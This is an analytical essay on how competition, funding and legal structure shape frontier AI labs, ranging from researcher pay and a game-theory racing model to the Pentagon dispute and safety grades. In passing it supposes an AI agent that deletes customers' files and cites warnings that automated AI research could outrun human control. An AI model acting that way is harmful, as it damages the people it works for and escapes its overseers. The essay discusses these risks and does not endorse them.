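| Employer | Annual pay or offer |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI, new hires | $175,000 salary and a $125,000 target bonus |
| DeepMind, to John Schulman | $250,000 in total |
| Google, to Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock |
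| Facebook, to Andrew Tulloch | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Facebook, to Wojciech Zaremba | about $1.25 million, in a verbal offer |
| Apple | $550,000 in cash, and presumably stock |

Goodfellow's salary at Google was lower than the one OpenAI offered new hires, but he earned more than twice as much overall because Google also gave him stock, which a nonprofit can't issue. OpenAI tried to compensate by letting staff take their bonuses as shares in Y Combinator's startups or in SpaceX. Brockman estimated that a $125,000 bonus taken in Y Combinator stock might be worth $750,000 after eight years. He still worried that Tulloch would object to "such a large paycut", and asked whether OpenAI should raise its offers. Musk told him to raise them, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

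OpenAI could offer staff its own equity from 2019, but by 2025 the parent companies were bidding for them with the profits of much larger businesses. Meta bought a stake in Scale AI to hire its chief executive. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Meta also made such aggressive counteroffers to researchers that Google raised pay in response.

The advantage moved to the standalone labs in 2026. In a single week in June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel also went to Anthropic. Both labs were preparing to go public, and DeepMind employees said this was one of the attractions. They also blamed Google's slow progress and aggressive poaching by rivals. Nobody has reported what Shazeer or Jumper was paid, so it isn't clear how much the planned listings influenced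 either of them.

That attraction is temporary. Anthropic now gives new recruits publicly traded shares, much as Google does. A researcher hoping for a large gain from a listing has to choose OpenAI or a younger company, which helps founders who want to start another lab.

Researchers can also ask for things other than money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes asking recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates do so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The account is flattering to his own company, but the mechanism is plausible when a few hundred people are in such demand.

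### New labs founded out of distrust

OpenAI's founders wanted to stop Google from reaching AGI alone. In a February 2016 email, Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". He thought DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years.

Within nine years of OpenAI's launch, its founders and former staff had created the rival labs Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, which competed for the same researchers and chips.

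Amodei argues that a careful new lab can reduce the total risk by developing safety methods and setting an example that others copy, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He admits that this works better for a lab that is ahead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The founders of several labs have believed that they would be more careful than the leading lab. Some of them may be right, but every new lab adds to the competition.

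Distrust also affects the form a new lab takes. People who leave because they think one person or company has too much power have a reason to limit power in their own lab. OpenAI started as a charity, and Anthropic later created its trust. Their founders adopted unusual rules on control largely because of the same distrust that led them to start the labs, while the cost of competing pushed them towards selling shares.

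### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to show how competition can lead teams to neglect safety even when they all want to avoid a disaster.

Each team has a capability, which measures how good it is at building AI. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

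Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team has two options.

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, which the second team values at 1 − *e*, so the second team expects *s*(1 − *e*).
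- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then succeeds with roughly that probability and values success at 1, so it expects almost *s* − *d*.

The second team does better by overtaking if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader therefore can't go above *d*/*e* if it wants to stay ahead, and going below it would only increase the chance of a disaster. So *s* = *d*/*e* when *d* is less than *e*, and the leader can choose complete safety when *d* is at least *e*. This matches the paper's formula, which applies to any number of teams if *d* is the gap between the best two.

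Suppose the lead is 0.2. If *e* = 1, the leader chooses *s* = 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* = 0.4, the leader chooses *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. In the second case, the follower expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it lets the leader win and just under 0.3 if it overtakes, so it has no reason to cut corners further.

Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. The figures below use their formulas with *e* = 1 and each team's capability drawn at random between 0 and 1.

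| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Every team knows every capability | 67% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous when capabilities are public, because the best two teams tend to be closer together in a larger field, which leaves the leader less room for precautions. More teams also increase the danger when no team knows any team's capability, even its own. With five teams, for example, each expects to win only a fifth of the time. Lower safety hurts a team's own project only if it wins, so each team has less reason to be careful. But if each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger when skill matters much more than corner-cutting, because the winner is then likely to be a highly capable team that doesn't need to take risks.

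The paper's most surprising finding is that information about rivals increases the risk. A leader that can see a rival close behind knows that skipping a test might change who wins, which it couldn't know if the rival's progress were hidden. If this applies to real labs, publishing test scores adds to the risk, and so does listing on the stock market, because a listed lab must disclose a lot about its business. Parekh, for example, expects OpenAI to consider Anthropic's newly public margins when it sets its prices.

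### What a legal form could change in the model

The paper does not discuss legal forms, so any link between them and its variables is an interpretation. The most natural link is between enmity (*e*) and a promise like the one in OpenAI's 2018 Charter to assist a rival that came close to AGI first. A team that intends to keep such a promise has a low *e*. In the example with a lead of 0.2, reducing *e* from 1 to 0.4 cut the chance of disaster by 30 percentage points.

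Only the follower's enmity matters in that calculation, because the follower decides whether to overtake. The leader must also believe the follower's promise, or it will keep cutting corners to stay ahead. OpenAI's clause was therefore potentially useful in 2018, when Google was ahead, and much less useful when OpenAI led.

Owning part of a rival can lower enmity even when neither company has promised anything. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and Alphabet owns part of Anthropic, so each would profit if the lab it partly owns won. Paying staff in their own lab's shares probably has the opposite effect, because they lose money when a rival pulls ahead. Altman's 2015 plan to pay researchers with stakes in unrelated startups would have avoided this.

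An organisational form that lets a lab raise money can change the lead, *d*, and the effect on safety depends on which lab raises the money. If the leader does, its lead grows and it has more room for precautions. If the follower raises enough to halve a lead of 0.2, then with *e* = 0.4 the leader's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. A lab that is behind may be right that it needs to sell shares to compete, but selling them can still make the race more dangerous.

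These percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity and left out uncertain information about rivals. They also kept each team's capabilities fixed, whereas real labs spend billions trying to change theirs. In the model, one team wins permanently, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each fallen behind and caught up again.

The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* points out that teams have some reason to make their systems safe because they want them to work. The objection is fair for labs with business customers, who won't pay for an agent that deletes their files. The discussion also includes a suggestion to add a government regulator that could punish teams for cutting corners on safety.

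### Whether all forms converge

Competition seems to push AGI labs towards becoming ordinary companies, though it may not turn every lab into one. OpenAI went from being a charity to offering shares with uncapped returns in ten years, xAI dropped its status as a benefit corporation, and DeepSeek eventually took money from outside investors.

Some labs have resisted competitive pressure. Those that stayed nonprofit are weak counterexamples, because they avoided the pressure mainly by not trying to match the largest companies' training runs. Safe Superintelligence is a better counterexample, since it has apparently still sold nothing, but it has investors like any other startup and needed Nvidia's help to scale up its research.

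The organisational forms have converged in how they raise money. Every lab near the frontier either sells shares or belongs to a company that does.

The labs have not converged on who controls them. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and Zuckerberg controls Meta, while Microsoft's shareholders are widely dispersed. When Anthropic sold shares, it warned that it had a "novel capital and corporate governance structure", in which the trust and the founders keep control, but investors still bought the shares.

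Competition may even have helped Anthropic keep its structure, because investors afraid of missing out on a leading lab lack the leverage to demand voting rights. OpenAI's listing will be a harder test, because its investors were already holding back in the autumn of 2026 and could ask for concessions. If the Foundation keeps its power to appoint directors through the listing, that will be good evidence that competition for money doesn't have to decide who controls a lab.

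### The 2026 calls to pace development

People inside the labs had begun to describe competition as a problem they couldn't solve alone. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does.

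On 28 July employees of several labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They argued that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

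SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including staff at the startups Thinking Machines and Inherent. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the total had passed 1,200 a day later. Willison (2026) later reported 1,324 signatories, including Sutskever.

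OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes a comparison between the number of early signatures and the number of staff each company has on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The differences are weak evidence about legal form, because Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI and Amodei signed the letter himself. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX's AI unit was the only conspicuous absence.

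Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter played down the danger. Mowshowitz agreed, but argued that stronger wording would have drawn fewer signatures. In September the lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state AI safety laws went further, urging the labs to work together to pace development themselves. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), said coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

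That month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that labs must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He proposed three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Amodei wrote that the second "requires industry-wide coordination". Mowshowitz found a claim in Anthropic's S-1 that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. If so, slowing down alone would badly hurt the company.

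The racing model gives some support to Amodei's position. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the leader alone raises its level to 0.6, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.4, and would rather do that than lose. The chance of disaster then rises from 50% to about 60% because the less careful team wins.

If an agreement instead forces both teams to choose complete safety, the leader still wins and there is no disaster. The follower also gains, since its expected value doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. But if *e* = 1, the follower gets nothing from a rival's success with or without the agreement, so it has no reason to sign.

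The same example shows why rivals might be suspicious of a leader who proposes a slowdown, since an agreement that binds everyone equally preserves the leader's advantage. Altman and Musk nevertheless responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei wrote the essay.

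Competition law also restricts agreements between rival companies. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. In November he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast labs could use AI to build its successors. He also described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken in the same direction. But no lab's charter or trust can bind its competitors, so the wider plan depends on Congress. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

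## Whether the form changes what a lab does

A lab's charter should at least affect the lab itself, even though it can't bind competitors. The founders who designed capped profits, trusts and special shares all assumed that these would change what a lab did when pursuing its mission cost money. The closest thing so far to a common test of that assumption came in 2026, when the Pentagon offered several labs much the same terms for military work.

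### The Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The following January it decided that its AI suppliers would have to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic already supplied Claude for classified work, but it wanted to keep its bans on using the model for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It refused the Pentagon's terms, which xAI accepted in February.

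On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Croxton (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours. The company said the agreement respected the same two limits, but it also accepted the principle of any lawful use. Limits that rest on existing law can loosen if the law changes or if the government's lawyers interpret it more loosely.

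Google agreed in April, although more than 600 employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. Google's staff had been much more successful in 2018, when about 4,000 signed a petition against Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. About a dozen resigned over it, and Google let the contract lapse.

Anthropic sued the government in two courts in March. In August federal district judge Rita Lin ruled against the government, finding that officials had wanted to punish Anthropic publicly for criticising them. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Reuters called the decision a victory for Trump and the Pentagon (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

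The appeals court's majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of risk the law covers. Lin's ruling was still in effect at the time, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

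The majority's reasoning is a problem for anyone hoping to protect a mission through corporate structure. If restrictions on a model can make its developer an unreliable supplier, a board that faithfully enforces those restrictions gives the government a stronger reason to exclude the company.

Anthropic's refusal was also narrow, because the company had no general objection to military work. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes reports connecting Claude to an attack on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. Dario Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He added that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision.

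### Form, founders or customers

Google and xAI, which had no mission written into their structure, both accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI and Anthropic were both public benefit corporations (PBCs) with an outside body meant to protect the mission, but only Anthropic refused. A mission-based form was not enough for a refusal, and it doesn't seem to be necessary either, since Google was an ordinary company when it gave up Project Maven.

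Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a weak explanation for the refusal, because it had chosen only three of the six directors at the time. The fourth director it chose joined in April, more than six weeks later. The trustees may have encouraged Amodei to hold out, but nothing public shows that they did.

The founders' views explain more. Anthropic's founders started the company because they wanted to handle safety differently from OpenAI, and Amodei defended the two limits himself. But this explanation is too easy, because anything a lab does can be attributed to its founders' views afterwards.

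Customers probably mattered too. SpaceX, which owns xAI, launches military satellites, and Google sells cloud services to government agencies. Either could have put other business at risk by refusing. Anthropic sold mostly to companies and software developers, so it had less government work to lose. OpenAI also had less to lose, but it accepted.

Form may have helped Anthropic less visibly, by limiting investors' power on the board. Investors had chosen only one of its six directors, so they could not have overruled the founders even if they had wanted the contract. At an ordinary startup that had raised as much money, investors might well have held half the board seats.

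### Two readings of the same companies

Maroussia Lévesque doubts that form makes much difference. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, looks at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which claim similar missions but have different structures, and compares each company's structure with what it did. If structure mattered, the three should behave differently when the mission conflicts with making money.

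Lévesque finds that the form doesn't change what a lab does, and that all three forms end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". He attributes this mainly to the rising cost of training and running models, which forces every lab to keep raising money. Even Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion.

The word "any" is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon dispute, in which Anthropic gave up one contract and put others at risk. A defender of the study could reply that the sacrifice was small, since the contract's $200 million ceiling was about 0.6% of that nine-month revenue, and that a reputation for having principles may attract customers and staff. That is fair about the contract, but the supply-chain label threatened much more than $200 million. The reply also makes the finding hard to test, because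 almost any decision can look like good business in the long run.

A weaker version of Lévesque's finding is easier to defend. None of these structures has yet led a lab to make a very large, lasting financial sacrifice that an ordinary company would clearly have refused.

Lévesque published the study on 19 November, the day Anthropic listed on the stock market. Lévesque expects listings to weaken the incentive to put mission above profit, but also to give outsiders new tools, including shareholder activism and the disclosures that securities law requires. Activist shareholders in Anthropic would have to rely mostly on disclosures and lawsuits, since they can't outvote the founders.

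Ofer Eldar of UC Berkeley and Mark Ørberg of Copenhagen Business School think the difference between forms matters more. In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), they distinguish two kinds of company that a mission-minded body can control. An "income-generating for-profit" earns money that a charity then spends. Carlsberg, for example, competes to sell beer while its foundation pursues charitable goals. A "socially oriented for-profit" is supposed to fulfil the mission through its own work.

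Eldar and Ørberg place Anthropic in the socially oriented group. They argue that OpenAI moved from that group to the income-generating one in October 2025, when it removed the caps on profits and its foundation promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience. OpenAI can now present a Pentagon contract as an investment that will eventually pay for medical research. Anthropic can't easily do this, so it has to ask whether such a contract fits with developing AI safely.

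This explains how two companies under the same PBC law can have different incentives. But Eldar and Ørberg wrote nearly two months after Anthropic's refusal, so they were fitting a theory to a result they already knew. OpenAI's charter also still requires directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. It is unknown whether anyone applied that rule to the Pentagon contract, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the nonprofit's safety committee reviewed it.

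Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund now holds roughly 5% of the company, so Anthropic's leaders could also argue that a profitable contract pays for charity. They should be less tempted to use this excuse than OpenAI's leaders because the fund doesn't control the company.

Another paper, which Fortune (2026) described in June, also favoured Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's, but argued that neither had resolved the conflict between mission and money. It criticised a rule that let a supermajority of investors end the trust's role. By October, Anthropic's charter no longer contained that rule.

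### Safety grades and legal forms

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a wider comparison. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, information sharing and governance. They used public documents and the companies' survey answers, with a cut-off of 3 June 2026. Each expert judged the companies against absolute standards and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results.

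Besides the American labs and DeepSeek, the index covers the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and the French company Mistral.

| Company | Legal form | Overall grade | Score | Governance grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | C+ | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | PBC controlled by a nonprofit | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Division of a listed company | C | 2.01 | C- |
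| Meta | Listed company | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | For-profit company | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | For-profit company | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | For-profit company | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | For-profit company | F | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the only two companies with a mission-based structure, had the highest scores. But OpenAI's score was closer to Google DeepMind's than to Anthropic's. OpenAI and DeepMind received the same grade in three of the six areas, and OpenAI's grade was one step higher in the other three.

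The ordinary companies range from 0.33 to 2.01. Legal form can't explain that spread, which is more than six times the gap between OpenAI and DeepMind. Meta also rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter and summer editions without changing its form.

The companies at the top may owe part of their lead to experts giving credit for an unusual legal structure itself, rather than for what the companies do. The evidence that the Future of Life Institute compiled for its previous edition included each company's legal structure, and the institute called those of Anthropic and OpenAI "uncommon". Such credit is most likely in the governance grades, where Anthropic had its largest lead over OpenAI.

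*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies for finding and managing catastrophic risks from their models. It used 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and assessed only what companies promise. Anthropic got 34% and OpenAI 33%, ahead of Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%.

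The difference was largest on risk governance, which covers who makes safety decisions and who checks them. Anthropic scored 49% and OpenAI 35%, against 15% for Meta and 12% for DeepMind. One would expect this gap if founders who care about control also write more careful rules about it. But the Abu Dhabi company G42 scored 38%, more than OpenAI, after the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write its framework. An ordinary company can apparently produce a good framework with the right help.

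A company with a good framework may not follow it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety report, even though it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. They also note that a company might be more careful in private than its framework suggests.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped one of the most demanding kinds of promise, a pledge to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

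This is probably the best support for Lévesque's view. A lab that promises to stop while rivals continue could lose its place at the frontier, and labs with very different structures all backed away from that promise. This also fits the racing model, in which a leader that becomes more careful on its own may lose to a less careful follower.

### Pressure from staff and partners

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, argues that mission-based structures may be guarding against the wrong people if they don't hold up well against financial pressure.

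The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the phrase "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to abandon their social commitments over time. Suppose a careful lab's shares trade at $100 and a bidder offers $110, planning to drop the lab's precautions. A shareholder with 1,000 shares would gain $10,000 by selling, but might care enough about safety to give up $1 million to save the precautions. If this shareholder's decision has a one-in-a-million chance of settling the outcome, however, the expected moral cost of selling is only $1.

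So the shareholder sells, and others reason the same way. (All these figures are invented.) Directors who want to keep their jobs can anticipate this, so they drop the precautions themselves to raise the share price before a bidder appears. Hart and Zingales add that many directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise shareholder value, which leads them to drop precautions even without a bidder.

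The proposed remedies take power away from shareholders. A founder can write social commitments into the charter, create shares with unequal voting rights, or set up a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic have used versions of all of these.

The Harvard chapter argues that this leaves out "superstakeholders", people and companies that a lab depends on and that also have a large stake in its future profits. They include staff paid in shares, and technology companies that invest in a lab and supply its computers. They can push a lab towards profit without winning a shareholder vote, as OpenAI's staff and Microsoft did after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. The chapter concludes that a lab has to take account of everyone it pays in equity, and expects both OpenAI and Anthropic to drift towards maximising profit.

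The argument works well for suppliers, whose informal control Weiss also warned about, but staff are less predictable. Google pays many employees partly in shares, yet thousands of them opposed Maven and hundreds opposed the 2026 agreement.

The difference may be how much the staff stood to lose. OpenAI's employees in 2023 were about to sell shares, and the board's decision threatened the sale. A single Pentagon contract makes almost no difference to Alphabet's share price. If this is right, staff will often defend a lab's mission when they have little to lose, but they will be least reliable in a crisis that threatens the lab's value.

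A stock market listing could reduce this problem by letting employees sell their shares. An employee who has sold most of them has less to lose from a cautious decision. But new recruits will keep receiving shares, and the suppliers' influence doesn't depend on whether a lab is listed.

### Why comparing labs proves little

Very few labs have unusual structures to compare. In *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure*, Idris found only four among 96 American AI startups. With so few cases, one chief executive's stubbornness can look like an effect of the structure.

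Founders also choose their lab's form, and those who worry about AI may be more likely both to create a trust and to refuse a Pentagon contract. The two could therefore go together even if the trust had no effect. Assigning forms to labs at random would be a fairer test, but it isn't possible.

Much of what labs do is also hidden. The public knows about the delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested only because the committee's chair testified in Musk's lawsuit. Google may have had similar delays, but no court has asked about them. In classified work, even the company may not know what customers do with its model, as Amodei's answer about Minab shows.

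The successes of a good structure may be especially hard to see. If managers drop a risky plan because they expect the board to reject it, there is no vote or delay to report. Failures are more likely to reach the news, so outsiders may underestimate what a board achieves.

### One lab before and after

Following one lab through a change of form avoids some of these problems. The founders, most of the staff and the customers stay the same, so a change in what the lab does is less likely to be due to them. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 is the obvious case.

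OpenAI might have started selling advertisements even without its restructuring. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) notes that in May 2024 Altman called advertising "a last resort" for OpenAI. In January 2026, less than three months after the restructuring, the company announced personalised advertisements. But the old caps had limited how much investors could take out of the company, not how it could earn money. OpenAI was also expecting a heavy loss for the year, which would have been a strong reason to sell advertisements under either form.

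OpenAI's safety rules changed too. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, commits the company to stop developing any model that reaches critical capabilities in certain dangerous areas. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which Not For Private Gain considers much weaker. The new document leaves out that commitment and says OpenAI "may" seek outside input on its tests, whereas the older one has outsiders carry out evaluations. It also applies mainly to released models, while the Preparedness Framework covers models used only by OpenAI's staff.

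The restructuring may not have caused this either. OpenAI wrote the new framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI rules. California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, so any company's lawyers would want it to promise less. The older framework also stayed in force, and OpenAI paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached the critical level for hacking.

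A before-and-after comparison therefore needs a second lab that faced the same laws and competition but kept its form. For example, OpenAI, Google and Meta all weakened their pledges to pause, but only OpenAI changed its form, so a cause common to all three, such as competition, is more likely than the restructuring.

xAI offers a different kind of test. When it quietly dropped its benefit-corporation status in May 2024, the directors' legal duty changed while the public's expectations stayed the same. In principle this is a good way to isolate the effect of the duty. In practice xAI had released its first model only six months earlier, which leaves little earlier conduct to compare, and Musk controlled the company throughout.

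OpenAI's planned listing could provide a better comparison. A critic quoted by Fortune expects that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to relax the 2025 agreement if the company's structure hurts its valuation. If the attorneys general agreed, outsiders could check whether the safety committee delayed fewer models under the new terms, but they would need a record of earlier delays, which OpenAI has not published.
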